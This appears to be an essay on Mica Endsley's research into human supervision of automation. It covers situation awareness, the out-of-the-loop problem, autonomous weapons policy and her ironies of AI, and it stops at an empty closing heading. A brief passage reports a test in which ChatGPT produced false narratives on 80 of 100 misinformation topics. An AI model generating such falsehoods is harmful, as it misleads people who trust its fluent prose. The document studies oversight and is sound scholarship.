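# Mica Endsley on human control and full autonomy

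## Why people supervise automation badly: the research behind Endsley's position

Mica Endsley is an American engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, and she was Chief Scientist of the US Air Force from 2013 to 2015. She developed the standard theory of situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them. She holds that highly automated machines will keep making mistakes, so people must be able to oversee and correct them. She also holds that designers should give the person and the machine a shared picture of the situation instead of removing the person.

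Endsley set out her position in the Air Force report *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) and in later writing on AI. It rests on some forty years of experiments and accident reports, many from aviation, showing that people who watch a machine do a job are slow to notice when it goes wrong and slow to take over.

### Situation awareness, levels of automation and meaningful control

Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 as having three levels. A person perceives the relevant things in their surroundings (level 1), understands what those things mean for the task (level 2) and predicts what they will do next (level 3). The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses this definition.

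In her 2000 lecture *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley explained that the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, involved trouble at every level of situation awareness. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R. They entered R into the flight management system, the computer that steers along a programmed route. In its database R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. More than a minute passed before the pilots noticed (level 1), and they then spent several minutes working out what had happened (level 2). They turned back towards their course while still descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain. They knew their altitude, but Endsley saw no indication that they knew how close the terrain was, so they could not project where the descent would end (level 3). Their display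 showed the route clearly from above but did not show terrain.

Endsley and David Kaber, an industrial engineer, developed a ten-level scale for how much of a job the machine does. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) divides a task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. The levels differ in whether the person, the machine or both perform each function.

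| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Machine |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Machine |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Machine |
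| 7. Rigid system | Both | Machine | Person | Machine |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Machine | Machine |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10. Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Under supervisory control, also called having a human on the loop, the machine plans, chooses and acts while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, or full autonomy, the person has no role. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) describes what she calls flexible autonomy, in which the level of automation for a given task can shift as needs change.

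The term "meaningful human control" comes from a different debate, about autonomous weapons. The British group Article 36 brought it into that debate in 2013 to argue that a person nominally in charge of a weapon may have no real say over what it strikes. Campaigners and some governments have since argued that states should legally require such control over every weapon. Engineers and philosophers also treat it as a design goal, for cars as well as weapons, and ask what a system must show its operator, and how much time it must leave, for the operator's control to be real. The legal and design requirements can differ, because a law may hold a person responsible for a machine whose design leaves that person helpless. People still dispute how much control is enough in either sense. Endsley is concerned with the operational question of whether somebody can understand the machine and redirect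 it in time.

### From Bainbridge to the out-of-the-loop problem

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, gave the problem its classic statement in "The Ironies of Automation" (1983). An irony, as Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain her usage, is a solution that makes the problem bigger. Designers try to eliminate the operator, but they can automate only what they can think how to automate, and the operator inherits the rest, often without adequate support. So the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the operator's contribution. The operator also needs skill simply to judge whether the machine is working properly, and someone who no longer does the job has few chances to keep that skill. On top of this, the company bought the automation because it was cheaper or more reliable than the operator, and then told the operator to check it.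 (Endsley has since borrowed the form for five ironies of AI.)

Human factors researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley's paper describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not know the engine was failing. When the autopilot reached its limit, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it, seconds before it would have hit the water. At Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. They relied on an automatic warning to catch that mistake, but the warning system failed, and the crash killed all but one of the people on board.

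Accidents show that people supervise automation badly, but not why. In the laboratory, Wickens and Kessel found that people removed from control of a system react more slowly and less accurately. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* lists this result among the early evidence. Endsley and Kiris (1995) investigated the cause in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions from stored rules, and then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept while working with the program was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

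Endsley names three ways automation lowers awareness. The most familiar is a lapse of vigilance. People who scan displays for a rare event stop seeing it, and they look less the more they trust the machine. Automation also changes the feedback that reaches the operator. In the 747 case, the autopilot was making unnoticed corrections that a pilot flying by hand would have had to make. The third way is the shift from active to passive processing. People build up an understanding of a situation by planning, choosing and acting, so if they only accept or reject another controller's actions, they can follow each step and still not understand the situation as a whole.

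Endsley and Kiris judged this last shift the most likely explanation of their results. If they were right, designers would have to give the person supervising the automation a real share of the work. Better alarms and stricter instructions to pay attention address vigilance and feedback, but a person can watch a screen faithfully and still be passive.

Kaber and Endsley tested that remedy with thirty university students and all ten levels in the table. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for each one that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes, so each student needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times, at random, and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze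 the screen at random moments and asked the student what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. This is Endsley's standard measure, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

When the automation worked, students completed the most tasks at levels 2 and 3, where the machine helped carry out actions and the person did all the planning. Machine help with generating strategies slowed them down, perhaps because it gave them more to consider. When the automation failed, according to Endsley's 2000 lecture, people recovered most slowly where they had been able to queue up tasks in advance. Batch processing (level 3) seems to allow such queueing, so one of the best settings in normal operation may also have slowed recovery from failure.

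In *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, apparently a fuller analysis of the same experiment, Endsley and Kaber (1999) reported that people recovered less well when they had been removed from implementing the task, but that their awareness rose when the machine took over the deciding. Endsley's later explanation is that automation frees attention, which people can use to understand the situation until a competing task takes it up. In most studies awareness falls as automation increases, but her own data do not show a simple chain in which more automation reduces awareness and reduced awareness slows recovery.

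### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) turned this research into a general claim, the automation conundrum. As designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

People supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable. Someone whose machine errs every hour keeps checking it because the checks find errors. If the machine errs once a year, checks find nothing for months, so the person comes to trust it, sensibly attends to other work, and becomes less aware of the automated task. When a fault does occur, the supervisor has to notice it, work out what the machine was doing and what state it has left things in, and then act, possibly with rusty skills. The fault is also likely to be unusual because, as Bainbridge argued,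 engineers who have made a system robust have dealt with the common failures, and the remaining ones are those they did not foresee.

Experiments may understate this problem. People often miss the first failure of an automated aid and catch later ones more easily. Most studies put several failures into a single session, while a pilot or plant operator may see only one in a career.

The conundrum is also easy to overstate, because more reliable automation can reduce accidents even when it makes supervisors less attentive. Let *f* be the number of faults in a thousand hours of operation and *m* the chance that the supervisor misses or mishandles any one of them. Accidents then occur at a rate of *f* × *m* per thousand hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that better engineering cuts *f* from 10 to 1 and the resulting inattention raises *m* from 0.2 to 0.6. Accidents fall from 2 to 0.6 per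 thousand hours, although the supervisor is three times as likely to miss or mishandle a fault. Endsley's claim is about *m*. More reliable automation is more dangerous overall only if *m* rises by a larger factor than *f* falls, and the conundrum does not guarantee that. It does mean that a safety case cannot assume the supervisor will stay as alert as before the automation improved.

It also applies only while the machine needs a supervisor. Endsley wrote in her 2018 slides that autonomous vehicles have to outperform human drivers before they are safer on their own, and that until then they require a driver who is alert and able to intervene.

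The broadest experimental support is a meta-analysis, a pooled statistical analysis of earlier studies, that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. It examined the *degree* of automation, which rises when the machine does more or takes over later stages of the work, from gathering information through to acting on it. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) reports that across the 18 studies, a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but lowered situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, since the taller the tree, the harder it falls. A surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid, for instance, should work faster and more accurately than one with a modest aid, but perform worse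 when the aid is wrong. Wickens and his colleagues concede that few of the studies involved real operators doing complex real work.

Accident records show that experienced professionals fall out of the loop. Valerie Gawron reviewed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, from 1972 to 2013, and Endsley later sorted them by type. Some 58 per cent involved out-of-the-loop or awareness problems, 36 per cent involved difficulty directing the automation, and 27 per cent involved confusion about what it was doing, with some cases in more than one group. In 61 per cent, the automation had complex logic that did not behave as the crew expected or as the situation required, so much of the trouble began well before any pilot's attention lapsed. The review cannot show how often professionals fall out of the loop, because it leaves out flights on which the crew caught the fault and landed,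 and accidents that automation prevented.

### Evidence from a nuclear control room

The most serious contrary evidence comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent two decades running realistic simulator studies of industrial process control. In an earlier exchange with Kaber, they said they wanted to help designers through prototyping and experiments rather than mainly through "models of questionable predictive value". In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack prediction on professional operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator.

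Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system to help them test the plant's pressure relief valves, at four degrees of automation ranging upward from manual. In each scenario one relief valve stuck open, and a disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown followed. The crew was supposed to close a backup valve quickly to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. If the lumberjack model were right, the crews with the most automation should have done worst. Jamieson and Skraaning detected no reliable difference in response time or task performance, and situation awareness, as they measured it, rose with automation. They concluded that the model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

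Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted those ratings. They also objected that the failure was in a plant valve while the procedure system kept working, and a working procedure system may well help people deal with a broken valve. Endsley disagrees with Wickens on this last point because many real failures are just like that one.

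The objection to the awareness measure seems to me the strongest, or would if it stood alone. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared their ratings with experts' ratings.

An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, which is what they need to know to take over.

In response, the two researchers added equivalent data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis much more statistical power, and still saw no effect on response time or task performance. They defended the awareness questionnaire as a way to avoid interrupting realistic work, and they suspected that the operators' complaints might reflect unfamiliarity with a new system.

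Endsley added that the crews were working through a checklist, which is less likely to push people out of the loop than continuous control. She also objected that they had no competing tasks and that the display may have been unusually clear. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected the point about competing tasks because their operators were handling several developing problems at once. Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few null results cannot refute it.

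That last defence is reasonable, but if the effect depends on the type of task, the display, the training and the workload, then a designer cannot judge the danger from the degree of automation alone. That is much of what Jamieson and Skraaning set out to show. Other studies of professionals do not settle the matter. In one, twenty experienced air traffic controllers did better with an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft when the aid worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the effect's applicability to complex real work "an open issue".

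### Is situation awareness a cause or a label?

Safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized the concepts rather than the data. In 2004 they argued that terms such as "situation awareness" and "complacency" rename what they should explain. For example, an investigator sees that a crew flew into a mountain, infers that the crew had lost situation awareness, and then cites that loss as the cause of the crash, an explanation that no finding could disprove.

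In their 2024 paper, Hollnagel and Dekker object to more than this one term. They argue that human factors research adopted an engineering vocabulary and came to describe people as unreliable components, even though the variability of human performance is what lets systems work at all when conditions were poorly foreseen. Their practical position is close to Endsley's, since they also want people to have room to act, but they doubt her account of what goes on in those people's heads.

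In 2015 Endsley replied to her critics that they had misread the theory. She wrote that the three levels are not a fixed sequence and that people do not passively take in data and process it step by step. In her 2000 lecture she had already said that incoming information and a person's goals alternately direct attention. She also treated awareness there as something that displays, workload, training and automation raise or lower, so a loss of awareness needs an explanation as well as serving as one.

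Endsley's measurements are a better reply than her clarifications to the criticism that poor awareness is just another name for bad performance. SAGAT freezes a simulation and compares a person's answers with its true state at that moment, before anyone knows how the trial will end. The score can therefore differ from performance, as it did in the experiment with the coloured boxes, where automating the decisions raised awareness but recovery depended on who had been carrying out the actions. Other studies have found that people with better awareness take over faster after a failure, a result that the method of measurement did not guarantee.

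Dekker and Hollnagel's objection does hold for accident statistics. Endsley's lecture describes situation awareness as a major causal factor in 88 per cent of the human-error accidents in a review of major airlines from 1989 to 1992. Analysts inferred the loss of awareness afterwards, from reports of flights they knew had ended badly, rather than measuring it during the flights.

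## Autonomy in the Air Force and in weapons

As Chief Scientist, Endsley used the first volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) to turn these findings into advice for a service that wanted more autonomy. The Air Force published it on 22 June 2015, after she had left the post, and credited it to her in its announcement, *Air Force Releases Vision for Development of Autonomous Systems* (2015). The volume gives the views of the Office of the Chief Scientist, which advises the Air Force but does not make its policy.

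Endsley saw many uses for autonomy. She wanted drones that could keep operating when an enemy jammed their radio links, satellite networks that could reconfigure themselves under attack, and software that could respond to a cyber attack within milliseconds. But she expected most systems to be only partly autonomous over the following thirty years, so much of her advice concerns the people who would work with them.

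### Two reasons for keeping people involved

Endsley's first reason is that, for the foreseeable future, machines will not handle every situation. Automation tends to be brittle, working well in the situations its designers anticipated and needing help in the rest. Engineers can add hardware and software to cover more situations, but complex hardware has more ways to fail and complex software has more bugs. The added complexity also makes the machine harder to understand and predict. An enemy will try to create situations that nobody designed for, and can also attack through the communication links that let people intervene.

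Her second reason is that military command requires somebody to give the machine its goals, judge whether the mission succeeded and coordinate it with other forces. Endsley wrote that there will "always" be a need for this, "if only at a task/mission level".

The first reason is a forecast that weakens as machines improve, and Endsley expected the need for human intervention to decline. The second reason would hold even for a machine that never made a mistake, but it justifies much less supervision. A commander could choose the objective, redirect the machine when other forces changed their plans, and judge the result afterwards, without anyone watching the machine closely enough to catch an error. Endsley's case for an operator who can correct the machine during a mission therefore depends mostly on the forecast.

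### Flexible autonomy

Endsley's central proposal is flexible autonomy, in which control of a task, a subsystem or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between person and machine. The level can differ between functions, so an aircraft might fly itself while its pilot chooses what to look at. Endsley lists five factors that make an operator readier to hand over control:

- Trust: the machine can do this task in the present situation.
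- Verification: the operator can check its performance while it is working.
- Risk: a mistake would do little harm, or the operator can limit the harm, for example by confining the machine to a small area.
- Need: the job calls for something people cannot supply, such as very fast reactions, or would expose them to enemy fire.
- Partnership: the machine is easy to work with, and the operator can understand it and predict what it will do.

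The factors can conflict. Suppose a crew wants to send a drone into heavily defended airspace where the enemy is jamming radio links. Autonomy is most needed there, since the alternative is to risk a pilot, but the crew can no longer verify what the drone is doing. Endsley gives no rule for weighing the factors against each other. In most cases she leaves the choice to the operator, partly because making it helps keep the operator in the loop.

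Flexible autonomy also creates extra work. Each time control passes between the operator and the machine, both have to track who is doing what. An operator who loses track may assume that the machine is still handling a task it has handed back.

### Shared situation awareness

For that reason Endsley made shared situation awareness a condition of flexible autonomy. Team members have it when they share an understanding of what they both need for their decisions, even if they don't know all the same things. Two people looking at the same screen can interpret it differently, and a machine may also have different sensors and a different model of the world. So each side has to communicate its data, how it interprets them and what it expects to happen.

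Endsley says this shared understanding must cover the goals, the allocation of functions, the decisions each side has made, and how their tasks fit together. As an example of mismatched goals, she mentions a pilot who wants to abandon a landing and climb away (a "go-around") while the automation is still set to land.

The same case can illustrate all four. Suppose the pilot has seen a truck on the runway that the automation cannot detect. The pilot's goal is now to climb, while the automation's goal is still to touch down. The pilot pulls the nose up, believing that this disconnects the automation, but it still controls the engines and keeps their power low for landing, so the pilot and the automation are working from different allocations of functions. The automation has also not received the pilot's decision to climb, so it treats the climb as an error and tries to return the aircraft to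 the landing path. Their tasks now conflict, and the harder the pilot pulls, the larger the error the automation tries to correct.

The pilot needs to see that the automation is still set to land, which controls it is operating, and what it will do in the next few seconds. An indicator showing only that the automation is on would not help much. The automation also needs some way to receive the decision to go around.

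Endsley also wanted the machine to keep a model of how its human partner understands the situation. She presented this as a design goal and reported no trial of a machine that met it. She asked for an understanding that was both shared and accurate, but if person and machine rely on the same bad data, they can agree completely and both be wrong.

### Automate less, and let the machine criticise

Endsley's first guideline for designers is to "automate only where necessary", and then at the lowest level that will do the job. If operators are overworked, designers should first improve the displays and controls. Automation costs more, and it can replace manual work with the mental work of keeping track of the machine.

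Endsley encourages automation that carries out routine tasks or combines information into a clearer picture, and advises caution about automation that generates options or makes decisions. The evidence for this distinction is mixed. She cites later work with Kaber in support, but in their 1999 analysis people's awareness rose when the machine made the decisions. Her warning against letting operators queue up many tasks in advance fits the earlier experiments better, since participants who did this recovered slowly from failures.

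When a machine helps with decisions, Endsley prefers it to criticise a person's plan instead of proposing one. People who receive a recommendation combine it with what they already know, which can take longer than deciding alone, and a bad recommendation makes them more likely to choose badly. A critiquing system is used after the person has made a plan, so it cannot bias the original choice. Computers are also good at quickly simulating a plan under many conditions to find where it fails. Endsley wrote that critiquing systems had worked "much better", citing a 1994 study of flight planning. However, the person needs enough time to make a plan first.

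She also advised against making machines seem human. She wrote that a "glib conversational interface" could lead people to credit a system with abilities it lacks.

### When the machine may act alone

Endsley accepts that a machine must sometimes take over without waiting for permission, such as when a pilot has lost consciousness, a drone has lost contact with its crew, or an aircraft is about to hit the ground or another vehicle. The same applies when an incoming missile or a cyber attack leaves no time for a person to decide.

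Her main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16. It continuously checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and calculates possible escape paths. If a crash is imminent, it takes control at the last possible instant, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot with the wings level. The out-of-the-loop problem matters little here, because the system backs up the pilot and does not rely on the pilot to notice a fault and step in.

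Endsley's definitions do not quite fit her example of the collision system. She defines full autonomy as control of a function "without human guidance or the ability to intervene", and presents the system as a case of it. But on the next page she asks that machines acting alone in such emergencies show the operator clearly what they are doing and allow manual override. If the pilot can override the collision system, it is under supervisory control by her definitions. She may have meant that the machine can start acting without permission but a person must be able to stop it.

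Even on that reading, an override is useless to an unconscious pilot and nearly useless to someone with only a moment to decide. A shortage of time justifies automatic missile defence but also leaves people little chance to correct it. According to Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a US Army Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and sometimes incorrect, and they lacked training for that kind of supervision.

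### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In the passage that the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

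Endsley read the directive as requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise human judgement over the use of force. She singled out three provisions. First, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses contact with its operators, it must not attack targets that no authorised person had selected. Endsley's exceptions would still allow the platform to keep flying. Second, designers must minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Third, trained operators must be able to understand the interface, trace what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures.

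She concluded that the directive "implies that the airman is ultimately in control of the system". That reading is generous, because the directive allows weapons that choose their own targets, though it requires most of them to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding when and where to activate such a weapon, but have no control over what it then attacks. Endsley wanted more than this, including an operator who is well aware of the weapon's state and surroundings.

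A few weeks before the report came out, Endsley told reporters that there were "no plans" to remove people from the release of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. She described unmanned escorts that would carry extra weapons for a manned fighter, with the human flight leader aiming them through the fighter's sensors. She was describing the Air Force's plans in 2015, not making a commitment about the future. In the report she went further and called human decisions over force "a fundamental requirement". Her exception for incoming missiles complicates that, because defending against a missile may involve firing a weapon.

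The Department of Defense replaced the 2012 text with *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In a press release, reprinted by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department described the directive's core as unchanged. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision made the rules clearer, with a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee reviews, but imposed no major new limits. In a small change that suits Endsley's argument, the department now asks for "transparent" rather than "traceable" feedback on a system's status.

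In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 then ordered a rewrite of the 2023 directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September, and a review every year after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes both the dispute and the memorandum. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

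Senator Ruben Gallego objected within a week, warning the Defense Secretary in a letter that a hurried revision could shorten testing and leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising around these weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a command the Defense Secretary proposed two months earlier.

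### Cummings's case for certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that human control is the wrong safeguard to insist on. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), published by Technology and Society, she points out that "meaningful human control" could describe a person who launches a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or one who watches it until impact and can abort. In the second case, the person must make a fatal decision in seconds, under stress and with poor information. Cummings does not consider this kind of control meaningful.

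She supports this with two cases in which people were in control throughout. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse, but planners working partly from faulty maps had given the wrong coordinates.

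Cummings wants two stages of certification instead. First, a senior human decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies under what conditions. Then the weapon's makers and military buyers have to prove, through rigorous testing, that it identifies targets and responds to changing events better than people would. She thinks weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile already meet this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she judged computer vision far too unreliable to identify moving targets, so people still had to do it. But she argues that if machines ever proved better, armed forces would be obligated to use them.

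Endsley and Cummings largely agreed about the technology of their day. Cummings would also still have a person choose the objective, which satisfies much of Endsley's second reason for human involvement. They differ over whether somebody should be able to intervene after launch. The research on supervision partly supports Cummings, because an inattentive or overloaded operator is a weak safeguard. Endsley's answer is to design the work so that the operator can do it properly.

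Cummings's own cases do not clearly favour certification. In the helicopter case, one controller aboard a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters into the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know. That was a failure of shared situation awareness, the problem Endsley wanted designers to solve. In Belgrade the mistake was in choosing the target, a job Cummings would leave to people, so even a perfectly certified weapon would have hit the same building. She accepts that such mistakes happen, but argues that it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

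Certification also depends on tests that did not exist when Cummings and Endsley wrote. Cummings conceded that engineers did not know how to test learning systems for possible errors. Endsley had warned in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all, and that machines that keep learning in use may begin to behave differently from one another. A machine might then no longer behave as it did when it was certified.

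Systems that learn also make human control harder. Puscas, who interviewed Endsley for the UNIDIR study in March 2022, credits her with the point that operators cannot easily train on such a system because it may learn one thing in training and another in operation. Endsley also repeated her view that supervisors need meaningful tasks. Her point about displays was similar to that of another interviewee, Matthew Johnson, who saw little value in showing an operator only a percentage, such as an 87 per cent probability that a target is legitimate. The study's recommendations to governments are Puscas's own.

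### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

A person can also make every decision and still act on a machine's mistake. On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that the US military, during the war with Iran, had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (relayed in Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). That belief came from an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one of CNN's sources believed the incident had almost started a war.

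Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system and overlook signs that it is wrong. He may be right, but he also notes that CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI or how anyone found the mistake. The analyst may have trusted a false answer, or may have asked a poor question and checked nothing. It is also not yet clear whether human oversight caught the mistake.

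The case is still awkward for Endsley's guidelines. She most favoured automation that gathers and combines information, and was most cautious about automation that decides. Here, as far as the reporting shows, the AI helped with information and people made all the decisions. She did ask that operators be able to see whether a machine's data are valid, but the commanders who sent the planes were reading an analyst's report and may never have seen the machine's output. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always left out the uncertainty in their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Endsley prefers that the analyst reach a conclusion and the machine then look for flaws in it. That might have helped, but only if the machine had better information about the cargo.

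Keating describes other cases in which human approval may have meant little. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon does not cover this arrangement, because a person formally approves each attack. In his letter, written three months before CNN's report, Gallego asked the Pentagon how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire from both AI targeting recommendations and autonomous weapons.

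## What Endsley asks of AI systems: shared awareness and meaningful control

When Endsley wrote her Air Force report in 2015, most automation followed rules that engineers had written. Most AI now relies on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following written rules. Endsley already knew the technology, having published work with S. H. Huang in 1997 on extracting understandable rules from neural networks. Between 2017 and 2023 she argued that machine learning has all the old problems of supervising automation and adds new ones.

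### The National Academies committee

In 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review research on people and AI systems working together. Endsley chaired the committee. Its eleven members also included Mary Cummings, who two years earlier had argued for certifying autonomous weapons instead of insisting on human control.

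The National Academies report concluded that for the foreseeable future AI would be "inadequate for operating on its own" in many complex and novel situations. AI performed badly outside the conditions of its training, struggled to recognise objects in noisy surroundings, had hidden biases and lacked a model of cause and effect. People would therefore have to manage it carefully. But the committee also accepted research showing that people supervise automation badly, and expected this problem to last however capable AI became.

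The committee's solution was to treat the person and the AI as a team in which the person generally has authority, "for both ethical and practical reasons". It judged that such a team would outperform either member alone only if people could understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its help and control it in time.

How to achieve this was largely unknown. The National Academies committee listed 57 research objectives, some of them 10 to 15 years off, and several concern whether parts of Endsley's programme would work. In 2015, for example, she wanted machines to keep a model of how their human partner understands the situation. The committee listed it as an open question whether such a model would improve an AI system's performance.

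### Five ironies of AI

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes five ways AI makes work harder for the people who are supposed to correct it.

The first irony is that AI is "still not that intelligent". Endsley argued that machine learning finds patterns without learning what causes what, so it cannot reliably predict what will happen in situations unlike its training data. She accepted that a program could beat people at Go, but Go is a tightly constrained problem with few of the odd cases that turn up on a road or a battlefield. Her main example was ChatGPT, then less than a year old. She called it an excellent mimic that could only rephrase the information in its database and often made things up. Language models actually generate text from patterns learned in training, rather than rephrasing a stored database of texts. Endsley was writing in 2023, and newer models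 have made much of her assessment out of date. The first irony matters to the rest of her argument because the other four describe obstacles to correcting AI, which would matter much less if AI did not need correcting.

Her second irony is that people understand AI less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Anyone supervising a machine relies on a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves and where it fails. A learned system has no readable rules to base that model on, and often even its developers do not know which features of a situation it responds to. Users have to learn its behaviour from experience, and an update can then change the system without their noticing. Endsley cites a 2021 paper by Druce and colleagues on a research programme to make AI explainable. They found that people easily adopt very inaccurate mental models of AI and are reluctant to give them up.

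People can often make up for an unreliable machine if they know when to worry. A driver who cannot see well, for example, slows down and looks harder. According to Endsley's third irony, more capable AI weakens this habit, because people pay less attention and don't realise how much they are missing. Her meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. One reason is that people cannot account for information they do not know is missing.

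She also uses interviews with Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023). Of these drivers, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency, 21 per cent over-reliance, and 15 per cent mind-wandering and fatigued driving. These percentages don't establish the contradiction Endsley sees in them, because the drivers who felt more aware may not be the ones who felt more complacent. The figures are also self-reports, which her own meta-analysis suggests are a poor guide to how aware people are.

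Endsley's own study of driving a Tesla Model S, published in 2017 and which she called preliminary, suggests how both groups could be right. With Autopilot on, a driver is freer to look around and may sometimes be more aware than when driving by hand. At other times the driver is less aware, because of complacency, low engagement and a lack of information about what Autopilot is doing. Drivers who can't tell when their awareness has dropped don't know when to pay closer attention. In a meta-analysis, *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities when partial automation was on. That supports Endsley's account of inattention, but neither the interviews nor the meta-analysis shows that the problem grows as the AI becomes more capable. Endsley bases that claim on the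 automation conundrum and the general difficulty of seeing how AI works.

The fourth irony concerns bias, which Endsley defines broadly to include any use of an AI system in conditions it was not trained for. She argues that more intelligent AI is more obscure, so people find it harder to tell where its limits are and when to use it. People are also a weaker check on the AI than they seem, because someone who sees its recommendation first tends to start from it and look for evidence that fits, which adds the machine's bias to their own. This was also why she had preferred machines that criticise a person's plan. Her example of the irony is the recommendation systems on social media, which researchers have found to promote misinformation. Viewers do not know why the system chose a video and may believe it more readily because it resembles the last one. The example shows that hidden selection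 can mislead people, but not that a more intelligent system would mislead them more.

Endsley's fifth irony extends her 2015 warning about glib conversational interfaces. People usually judge information by its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other information. A chatbot removes those cues by blending many sources into confident prose, so the more natural it sounds, the harder it is to know how far to trust it. Endsley cites a test from early 2023 in which Brewster and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 topics associated with known misinformation, and it produced false narratives on 80 of them. The test did not examine whether readers could spot the falsehoods. Endsley expected developers to filter out more of them but thought the missing cues would remain a problem. She therefore wanted every AI product to carry a label and name its sources.

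### What she means by meaningful control

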